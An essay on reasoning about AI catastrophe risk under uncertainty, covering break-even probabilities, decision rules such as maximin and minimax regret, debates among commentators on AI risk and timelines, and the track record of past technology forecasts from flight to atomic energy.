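The break-even probability is the probability of the loss at which a precaution's expected benefit equals its cost. If a precaution costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the chance of a $10 trillion loss, the break-even probability is 10 billion ÷ (0.1 × 10 trillion), or 1%.

An official who accepts these figures and rejects the precaution as too expensive is acting as if the probability of disaster were below 1%, even if the official says that nobody can know it. But the official can dispute the figures. The break-even probability rises to 10% if the precaution would remove only a hundredth of the risk, and falls to 0.2% if it would remove half. The official can also reject the rule of comparing costs with expected benefits. People who especially dread very large losses would pay for the precaution at a lower probability,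 and people who want proof before the government acts would refuse it even at a higher one.

Rejecting a precaution sets only an upper limit on the implied probability, and accepting one sets only a lower limit, but several decisions together can narrow the range. For example, someone who accepts a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.1% and rejects another with a break-even probability of 1%, both on cost grounds, is acting on a probability between the two.

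Applying the test requires an estimate of the chance of disaster given AGI, as well as an opinion about dates. Suppose an agnostic keeps the whole range of 2.6% to 33% for AGI within ten years, and thinks the disaster can happen only if AGI arrives. For the chance of disaster in that decade to reach 1%, the chance of disaster given AGI would have to be 38% at the low end of the range and 3% at the high end.

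### Break-even analysis in government

Regulators have long used this kind of reasoning, usually because they don't know how large a rule's benefits are. Under US federal guidance, agencies were supposed to ask how small the unmeasured benefits could be before a rule stopped being worth its cost. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, set out how agencies should do this in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014).

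In 2014, for instance, the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in all vehicles sold after 2018. It estimated that the rule would cost $546 million to $620 million and bring measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. It justified the rule by citing benefits it had not priced, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. Sunstein estimates the shortfall at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions, and notes that the department never did a formal break-even analysis. American regulators valued a statistical life at about $9 million, so for the rule to break even, the unpriced benefits had to be worth at least as much as saving about 22 more lives. Readers can judge for themselves whether that is plausible.

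Sunstein mainly advises agencies to look for limits. An agency that knows a rule's benefits are worth at least $200 million can approve a $200 million cost without knowing anything more. If it can't find limits, it can compare the benefit with something regulators have already priced, as the camera example does with lives. If that fails too, it should say what information is missing and when the rule would be justified. Sunstein concedes that all this falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis.

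Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applied the method to cases where nobody can assign probabilities, with AI as one example. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it even if they can't say which figures in that range are more likely. He calls this kind of situation, where the range is known but the probabilities within it are not, bounded uncertainty. He thinks officials may often be able to say something like "the risk of catastrophe is above 1% but below 5%". That would justify the $10 billion precaution, since every probability in the range is above the break-even point. A range of 0.1% to 5% would not be enough to decide, because part of it falls below that point.

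Break-even analysis fails when there are no useful limits on the possible costs and benefits. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs could be anything from zero to human extinction and whose benefits could be anything from zero to trillions of dollars. He asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But he considers such pure uncertainty "pretty rare".

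He accepts that choices reveal probabilities, and that one could calculate them from regulators' decisions about AI. He adds that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would set policy by those. So the break-even test can show what odds would make a recommendation sensible, but it can't show that the odds are right, or that the person who made the recommendation ever considered them.

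### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Tyler Cowen of a fallacy in which someone says that a situation is completely uncertain and concludes, "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander compares this with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans. There was no evidence that it couldn't, either, because nobody had yet studied the question.

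Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% and asked for Cowen's figure. Alexander suspected that the phrase "a distant possibility" let Cowen avoid being accused of ignoring the risk without having to defend a number.

Cowen's essay anticipated part of this objection. He imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land safely, and answered that staying on the ground was not an option. He argued that life for most living Americans had rested on American dominance abroad and an absence of radical technological change, and that both were ending. Since people would face radical uncertainty anyway, he argued, they should at least get the benefits of AI.

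But even if no option is safe, some can be more dangerous than others. A passenger who must take one of two doubtful planes still wants to know which is more likely to crash. Cowen also says AI is the technology ending the period without radical change, so the decision he is discussing partly determines whether and how quickly that period ends.

His essay makes a better argument, that slowing down would not help. Cowen thought that international cooperation was not available, that waiting might produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), and that AI could help with other threats to humanity. In the formula, he thinks *r* is close to zero or negative. If he is right, slowing down is a bad idea however high *p* is.

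How close to zero *r* has to be depends on the size of the loss. Suppose slowing down costs $1 trillion and removes 5% of the risk. If the loss is $10 trillion, the break-even probability is 200%, so slowing down can't be worthwhile. But Cowen was writing about extinction. If we crudely value eight billion lives at the American figure of $9 million each, the loss is $72,000 trillion and the break-even probability is about 1 in 3,600. To reject the slowdown on cost grounds, Cowen would have to think that extinction was less likely than that, that slowing down would cost far more than $1 trillion, or that it would hardly reduce the risk.

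Cowen plainly believed the last of these, so his advice doesn't commit him to a tiny probability of extinction. It does commit him to forecasts that governments would fail to cooperate over AI and about what would happen if America slowed down alone. Alexander's criticism applies better to Cowen's claim that the risk "should not impress you very much" than to his case for going ahead. But that case still relies on forecasts, and Cowen would need to defend them as he expects other people to defend theirs.

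Cowen also supported alignment research and had funded some of it. His stated reason was that people do the same kind of work to improve every technology, so the grants may not imply any minimum probability of disaster.

### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of extinction risk little better than guesses. They accept that if billions of lives are at stake, the expected loss from even a 1% risk is so high that governments should spend vastly more on reducing it and consider stopping AI development. They object to using an unreliable number in a calculation that can justify so much.

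They argue instead that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In a footnote, they add that those who call for restrictions must justify their probability estimates and respond to the objection that these are too high. They would demand the same from anyone who used a low estimate to argue for restrictions, but they expect few people to do so.

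Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restrictions therefore does not imply that they put the risk below some break-even probability. Similarly, jurors may acquit a defendant they think is probably guilty because the prosecution has not met the required standard.

A reader commenting under the essay objected, much as Hickman did, that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim, so they can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. Their argument from liberty doesn't need that claim, because the burden of proof would still fall on the people who wanted restrictions. They would be more consistent if they dropped the claim or supported it with the kind of evidence they demand from others.

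The same reader pointed out that good policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, which amounts to asking for a break-even probability of about zero. Such policies are easy to support, but the test excludes anything that works like insurance. For example, most people think it sensible to own a fire extinguisher, even though it would be a waste of money if the risk of fire were negligible.

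Putting the burden of proof on one side also has a drawback when the other side's choices affect third parties. People harmed by a company's dangerous system would not have agreed to the risk, and they could argue that their freedom counts too. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule seems most persuasive for severe restrictions with uncertain benefits, such as a ban on open models, and much less persuasive for requiring a company to test a system before releasing it. They accept a similar distinction, since they think forecasts need less justification when the stakes of a policy are lower.

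Another commenter pointed out a problem with using the formula for AI, since *p* is supposed to be the risk without the precaution. For an asteroid, that is the chance that it hits Earth if nobody tries to divert it. AI has no such natural baseline, because it exists only through human effort, and companies already work to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The commenter concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe were useless, which goes too far, since a government comparing two policies needs only an estimate of how the risk differs between them. But estimates of extinction risk are usually published without the policies they assume, so they are hard to use in the formula.

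### Reading a date into a refusal

Critics have also tried to infer a person's probability distribution from the forecasts that person attacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long refused to say when superhuman AI will arrive. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated the computing power that transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050. Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), and in 2025 he was still criticising Open Philanthropy for relying on such dates.

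In a discussion under his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky said that people could do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying a lot of wrong things. He summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", and added that if she insisted on hearing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long.

One critic, in the comments collected in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that Yudkowsky had an implicit median of 2028 to 2030. The critic cited Yudkowsky's even-odds bet with Bryan Caplan in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. The critic also cited his December 2022 remark that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten, and took it to imply a median of late 2028. According to the critic, Yudkowsky had also treated people who believed in 2050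 as fools, which would be unfair if AGI arrived after 2037. The critic put the chance that AI capable of destroying humanity would arrive only after 2037 at close to 50%, and argued that Yudkowsky's implied forecast would then turn out worse than Cotra's explicit one.

These pieces of evidence are not equally strong. When Yudkowsky told Cotra that her timelines were too long, he committed himself to a median before 2050, if he meant it as an answer about the date. His remark about kindergarten is much weaker evidence, because "a fair chance" can mean 20% as easily as 50%, and he made it while arguing that AGI would take surprisingly long to follow from ChatGPT. The bet is also weaker evidence than it looks. Like Caplan's later end-of-the-world bet, it works as a loan. Yudkowsky must repay double the amount, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Over thirteen years, that is between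 5% and 6% a year above inflation, a rate some borrowers would accept without expecting the world to end. Yudkowsky has also said that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief.

The forecasts a person criticises are also a poor guide to their own, because people criticise the errors they think matter most, which need not be the ones furthest from their own view. The critic could recall only one occasion on which Yudkowsky had pushed back against very short timelines, the kindergarten remark. Yudkowsky replied that he had disapproved of the title of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, but had not objected publicly because he expected that to have no effect. He may also have attacked the 2050 estimate more often because he thought it was influencing a large funder's grants.

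The critic's point about fairness is harder to answer. If Yudkowsky wants others to lose credibility for forecasting 2050, he should say what arrival date would show that they were closer to the truth than he was. Refusing to forecast protects him from being wrong, but it also means he can't claim that events have proved his forecast right.

### Rules that need no probabilities

An agnostic can try to avoid all these inferences by choosing a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. The best known is the worst-case rule, or maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Another is minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result someone gets and the best result they could have had in the same circumstances.

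Suppose a precaution costs $2 trillion and completely prevents a $10 trillion AI disaster. The results depend on whether the disaster would happen without it.

| | Uneventful world | AI disaster | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 8,000 |
| Precaution | −2,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 | 2,000 |

Both rules recommend the precaution. Its break-even probability is 20%, so following either rule leads to the same choice as believing the disaster has a more than 20% chance of happening. Someone who put the chance at 1% would expect to save only $100 billion by spending $2 trillion, but would still have to spend it under either rule.

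The philosopher John Rawls, who made the worst-case rule famous, thought it suited only situations where people have no reliable probabilities, care little for gains beyond the minimum the rule secures, and could hardly accept some possible results of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy. He imagined a choice between one option that leads to either $100 or being shot and another that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any probabilities, most people would take the second.

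Sunstein replies that real precautions rarely require so little sacrifice. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown odds and many lesser hazards with known ones. If it spent heavily on removing even one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

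He rejects, however, economists' common objection that the worst-case rule makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk. He answers that this assumes people can assign probabilities, which someone in pure uncertainty denies. He advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad results, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Duke and Sunstein (2022), in *Freerolls and binds*, similarly recommend looking for freerolls, a poker term for bets with little to lose and a lot to gain.

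The example above leaves out the possibility that the precaution does harm. A pause in AI development might let less careful developers take the lead, as Cowen fears. Suppose there is a third possible world, in which the precaution causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

| | Uneventful world | AI disaster | Precaution backfires | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
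| No precaution | 0 | −10,000 | 0 | −10,000 | 8,000 |
| Precaution | −2,000 | −2,000 | −12,000 | −12,000 | 12,000 |

Now the precaution is the worse choice under both rules, although nobody has learned anything about how likely any of the worlds is. Adding a fourth world with a $15 trillion disaster that the precaution would prevent for $2 trillion would reverse both results again. The recommendation therefore depends on the agnostic's judgement about which worlds to list, rather than on a judgement about how likely each one is.

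Gardiner recognised that the list needs limits and said it should include only realistic threats. But calling a threat realistic means judging it likely enough to count, which is a rough judgement of probability. In the three-world example, someone who assigned probabilities would take the precaution only if they thought the AI disaster was at least 20 percentage points more likely than the backfire. An agnostic who lists the AI disaster but omits the backfire has in effect taken a position on that comparison.

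Robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, is less sensitive to a single extreme case because planners look for a policy that does reasonably well across many scenarios. Suppose they count a loss of up to $3 trillion as acceptable. In the three-world example, the precaution and doing nothing are each acceptable in two of the three worlds. If a computer generated a hundred variations on the AI disaster and ten on the backfire, the precaution would look much better, but only because the planners had asked for more disaster scenarios. Alexander's list of a hundred things that visiting aliens might do has the same problem.

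Planners who use the method well look for the conditions in which a policy fails and then try to design a better one, rather than simply counting scenarios. A government might, for example, pay to monitor AI systems and prepare a response to use only if signs of danger appeared. Suppose this cost $300 billion in the uneventful and backfire worlds and limited the loss to $4 trillion in the disaster. It would beat both other options under the worst-case rule and under minimax regret. Compared with doing nothing, its break-even probability would be about 5%, instead of 20% for the full precaution. Someone who thought the disaster less likely than that would still have reason to refuse the policy, and it would be useless if the danger came too quickly for anyone to respond.

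### Scenarios and triggers

In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments treat the possibility of AGI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11. Planners prepare for such events because they are plausible and would matter a great deal, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds. Governments would then ask how to prepare for a range of futures, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years.

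The report discusses a common argument for planning around early dates, that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, dangerous systems may go into use without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will merely have built up their expertise early. Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this argument. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and the inventions lost as a result can't be counted. They warn that the argument could justify almost any amount of spending. It does so by putting a very large *L* into the break-even formula, and estimating *C* and *r* as carefully as the size of the catastrophe guards against this.

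The report recommends starting with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Other measures make sense only on some timelines, and the report asks officials to say so openly. For example, strict safety requirements in the near term assume that powerful AI is coming soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it is not.

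The timing of a response should also depend on the problem it addresses. A model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be triggered by demonstrated capabilities and planned around the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait for observed effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to build the systems to deliver it beforehand, because new unemployment schemes take years of legislation. Sarma and colleagues want support for research to continue whatever people believe about when transformative AI will arrive.

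They also recommend choosing, in advance, observable events that would make officials reconsider their assumptions. Their examples are AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Officials who had planned for a late arrival should revise their plans if either happens. This approach is especially useful for agnostics, because they have to say which evidence would change their policy even if they won't state a probability.

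But the report advises against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. Sarma and colleagues think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their meaning once they are reached. For example, if a company's AI writes nearly all the code but people still direct most of the work, whether the company has passed the threshold for automated research depends on what "substantially" means. Without an agreed meaning, an official who dislikes the implications can always decide that the threshold hasn't been reached.

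## What became of earlier sceptical statements about technology

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to be suspicious of claims about what AI can't do soon. They recall that Wilbur Wright despaired of powered flight two years before he achieved it, and that The New York Times suggested powered flight would take a million years. People who doubt forecasts of rapid progress often cite the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

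Most past doubts about technology were either sceptical forecasts (it will never happen, or it won't happen for a long time) or agnostic claims (nobody can know). The famous examples below use the fairest wording that survives.

| Speaker | Statement | Form | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | People will not fly for fifty years | Not for a long time | He flew in 1903 |
| Simon Newcomb, 1903 | No machine using known materials and forces will carry people long distances by air | Never, without a great discovery | The Wrights flew 24 miles in 1905 |
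| The New York Times, 1903 | A working flying machine might take one to ten million years | Not for a long time | The Wrights flew 69 days later |
| Wilbur Wright, 1908 | He no longer makes predictions | Cannot be known | Nothing to check |
| Ernest Rutherford, 1933 | Anyone who expects power from transforming atoms is talking moonshine | Never, or not by present methods | A chain reaction ran in 1942 |
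| Enrico Fermi, 1939 | A chain reaction is a remote possibility | Improbable (10%) | A chain reaction ran in 1942 |

### Flight

Newcomb, an American astronomer, is usually cited as an expert who said that people would never fly, but his claim was narrower. In an essay that he published in October 1903 and reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he considered it proved that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. He thought flight might still become possible if someone discovered a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity. In the 1903 version, as Today in Science History quotes it, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the book,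 he called this only "not impossible". After Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled that Newcomb had dismissed the heavier-than-air machine as a mechanical absurdity.

His main argument was geometrical. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so a larger copy flies worse than a smaller one. He concluded that the first successful machine would be tiny. He also saw no safe way to land, because a machine would fall if it slowed down. And he argued that people had almost never solved a problem that earlier generations could not, unless they first discovered something entirely new.

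Simon Newcomb claimed that a flying machine able to carry a person would require a new metal or a new force. He argued that weight grows faster than wing area as a machine is scaled up. The geometry was correct, but he admitted that it applied only to machines of the same design, and inventors were free to change the design. The Wright brothers proved him wrong with spruce, cloth and a light petrol engine, all of which existed when he wrote.

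In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, reprinted by Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur Wright said that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He said he was so shocked by his "inability as a prophet" that he had refrained from all prediction since. Time gives the figure as a thousand years, and Yudkowsky and Soares repeat that figure. The exact number is uncertain because the remark was private and Wright recounted it seven years later, but fifty is better sourced because it comes from Wright himself.

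Wright did not keep his vow. On 1 January 1908 he wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that he still expected others to need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). Twelve days later, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, the French aviator Henri Farman won a prize for the first circular flight of more than a kilometre. Louis Blériot flew across the Channel the following year. Because Wright had not said what would count as an independent solution, he could have replied that a one-kilometre circle was hardly a solution, and that by the time of Blériot's flight the French had watched him fly for months and were no longer working independently.

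His letter also mentions three aviation pioneers working in France who had predicted two years earlier that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. It had not, so the sceptic had done better than the optimists in that case.

The New York Times's million-year estimate for a flying machine was partly a joke at inventors' expense. In the passage that Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce, the editorial writer guesses how long birds took to evolve wings, extrapolates to how long engineers would need, and adds that someone would also have to overcome the relation between weight and strength in materials. Business Jet Traveler's list also includes a statement attributed to Lord Kelvin, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, which is hard to trace to anything he wrote. In a better-documented remark, from an 1896 letter, he said he had no faith in any aerial navigation except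 ballooning, which expresses his own disbelief but doesn't quite say that flight was impossible.

### Atomic energy

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933 against looking for sources of power in the transformation of atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in Nature, summarised his warning as "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The Times, as quoted by Today in Science History, reported him as saying that anyone who expected such a source of power "is talking moonshine". Two days later, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that experiments had proved these hopes to be moonshine.

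The most important difference between later accounts of Rutherford's remark is whether it covered only existing methods. In one version, he limited it to the means and knowledge available at the time. In a biography published in 1939, he says that people are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale, which is close to "never".

A physics blog, Backreaction (2011), defends Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, arguing that he was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from a new particle accelerator. Getting energy that way is about as efficient as making antimatter in a laboratory to run an engine. He was right on that narrow point, since today's nuclear power stations use neutrons, not proton beams. But his audience would have learned nothing from his statement about whether another method might work.

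The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. Soon afterwards, as he was crossing a street, it occurred to him that an element whose atoms absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He searched for such an element for years without finding one. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* that he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and he cancelled his letter. Anyone who checked Rutherford's forecast at the end of 1938 would have found that it had held for five years and that its best-known opponent had just given up.

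Szilard thought splitting uranium would very likely release neutrons, and he wanted physicists to keep this secret from Germany. He sent his colleague Isidor Rabi to ask Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When the two of them asked Fermi why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia would not seem remote to him.

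Fermi achieved a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, so his 10% estimate that one was possible earns a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.30, both poor. The estimate could still have been reasonable when he made it. Fermi later recalled that a slightly higher or lower number of neutrons might have made the difference between a possible chain reaction and an impossible one, and in early 1939 nobody had measured that number. The story comes from Szilard, who told it some two decades later and whose own view had proved correct.

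### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have made many bad forecasts too. Simon's book predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but twenty years later no machine could do the work of a cleaner. In 1957, Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997.

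Fusion, the process that powers the sun, has been a longer disappointment. In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. A European experiment briefly produced more than a million watts of fusion power in 1991, and an American one in 2022 got more energy out of its fuel than its lasers had put in, but no power station runs on fusion. Bhabha's forecast was 16 years too early if the 1991 experiment counts, and more than fifty years too early if he meant useful electricity.

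*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but lists exceptions. Wireless telephony surprised even some of its promoters, and people in the industry underestimated computers.

### Why famous errors prove little

Collections of famous sceptical errors include only statements that turned out to be wrong, so they don't show how often sceptics were right. Suppose experts made 1,000 sceptical statements about technology in the last century. If 95% were right, there are 50 mistakes to collect, and if half were right, there are 500. A writer who wants five good stories could find them in either case, and the two lists would look the same.

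People quote only what Newcomb wrote about flying and overlook a doubt of his that was correct. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901), he described how Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Scientists had been ridiculed for calling the plan absurd, and Newcomb rightly sided with them.

Collections of old optimistic predictions have the same fault. Turchin describes a project called *The Future That Never Was*, which gathered predictions published in *Popular Mechanics* between 1902 and 1969. Its title suggests that most or all of them failed, although only some did.

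People also make the quotations more definite when they retell them. They leave out Newcomb's condition about known materials, turn fifty years into a thousand, and present a joke about evolution as a confident estimate. Measuring how often sceptics or optimists are right requires choosing the statements before checking how they turned out.

### Counting hits and misses

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from science and industry to rate each on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed.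 The experts liked those about the business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts, and were least impressed by those about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list, which could mean that they expected about that many of the innovations to arrive. Muehlhauser favours this reading because Kahn and Wiener gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so the hundred on the first list should have been likelier still. If they gave each forecast 92.5%, their average Brier score is 0.47, worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by giving every forecast 50%. Muehlhauser also considers a kinder reading in which they meant something like 65 to 90%, but even 65% gives an average of 0.29.

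Someone who had rejected every forecast on the list would have been right about 55% of the time, which is decent support for the habit of saying "not for a long time". But the abstract of Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. The same person would therefore have been wrong about most of the computer and communication forecasts.

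Kay (1998) reached a similar conclusion about the same book in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone in 1966 who projected past rates of progress forward, a common baseline for technology forecasts, would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

Muehlhauser notes that it's hard to tell which forecasts were difficult, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 for their odds on the same innovations. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges disagreed widely. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict anything in particular, although they wrote hundreds of sentences that read like predictions.

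Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a more positive conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists gave 637 ratings of forecasts in their own fields, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to those who knew most about the subject. They describe the overall accuracy as "quite high" and, like Albright, found that forecasts about information technology were much more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects.

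Their rules were generous, though. A forecast counted as true if any technologically developed country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. This sensibly separates technical progress from decisions about war and budgets, but it also means that a forecast of a weapon nobody wanted can count as a success. Every forecast was that something would exist, so forecasters were not penalised for omitting a technology that turned out to be important. One forecast was for a laser-guided tank munition, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles from their guns in the 1980s, although the original author may have meant something more specific.

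The caveats were also removed before experts judged the forecasts. If an author had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if certain research succeeded, the experts judged the statement that it would be available by 2020. An author who thought the chance was 30% would be marked right or wrong depending on whether the technology arrived, and nobody could check whether 30% was accurate.

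Other studies that Kott and Perconti describe show how much the result depends on the scoring rule. Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by up to six years either way. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Under that rule, a technology that arrives ten years early counts as a failure, whereas Kott and Perconti would count it as a success.

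In a study of mental health care, forecasters in 1981 had predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right. The study is unusual because it includes predictions that something won't happen and allows a simple comparison with chance. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 questions are too few to tell how much.

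In 2014, newspapers looked back at predictions the novelist Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier. Most called them highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had counted how many came true. At Karnofsky's request, the forecasting consultancy Arb Research has since collected a larger set of predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein from their non-fiction and interviews, and checked the ones with long horizons. Of those it could settle, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's had come true, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this a respectable record, given how ambitious many of the predictions were. But the writers rarely gave probabilities, and how ambitious a prediction was is a judgement made in hindsight.

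### Old predictions about AI

A well-known 2014 review of AI predictions by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh drew on 257 statements, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. The review is now of mostly historical interest, since it predates the large language models that have changed most people's forecasts.

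That pattern suggests that people chose comfortably distant dates instead of working them out from the evidence. A hit rate can't be calculated from the collection, because most of the deadlines had not yet passed and it includes only people who cared enough to publish a date. The review also examined some famous predictions individually. It rated the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the AI methods of his day would soon stall, more favourably than the founders of the field. Dreyfus was largely right for decades, but people remember him mainly for belittling chess programs and then losing to one.

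Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) looked at long-range forecasting more widely and found that past exercises reveal little about how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead tend to be. Most were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and hardly any had a baseline. Muehlhauser wanted to use the answer in making grants, so he had good reason to find one. His result supports a version of the agnostic's position, that nobody has demonstrated much skill at this range, but it is equally consistent with forecasters having had some skill that nobody recorded.

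### Measuring how unpredictable something is

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how quickly errors in forecasts of technology costs grow as the forecasts reach further ahead. They used the historical costs of 66 technologies and modelled each cost as a geometric random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, which is larger for technologies with more volatile costs.

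Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift by averaging *m* years of past changes, then extends that trend *τ* years into the future. Two things will make the forecast wrong.

1. Each future year brings a new shock. The variance of a sum of independent shocks is the sum of their variances, so after *τ* years it is *K*²*τ*.
2. The estimated drift is slightly off, because past shocks affected the average. Its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so the error grows *τ*-fold and its variance becomes *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

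The expected squared error is therefore

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

For short horizons, the future shocks matter most. Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, the mistaken drift matters more.

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels, whose cost had been falling by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of around 15%. With those round figures and a thirty-year record, the simple formula gives the following costs as a share of today's cost.

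| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 33% to 110% |
| 10 | 37% | 15% to 91% |
| 20 | 14% | 3% to 56% |

This calculation gives about a 99% chance that solar panels will be cheaper in twenty years than they are today. But the top of its twenty-year cost range is about 17 times the bottom, so it is reasonable to say that nobody can know what they will cost then. A forecaster with only five years of records would have a much wider range, from 1% to 160% of today's cost, and could not even be confident that the cost would fall.

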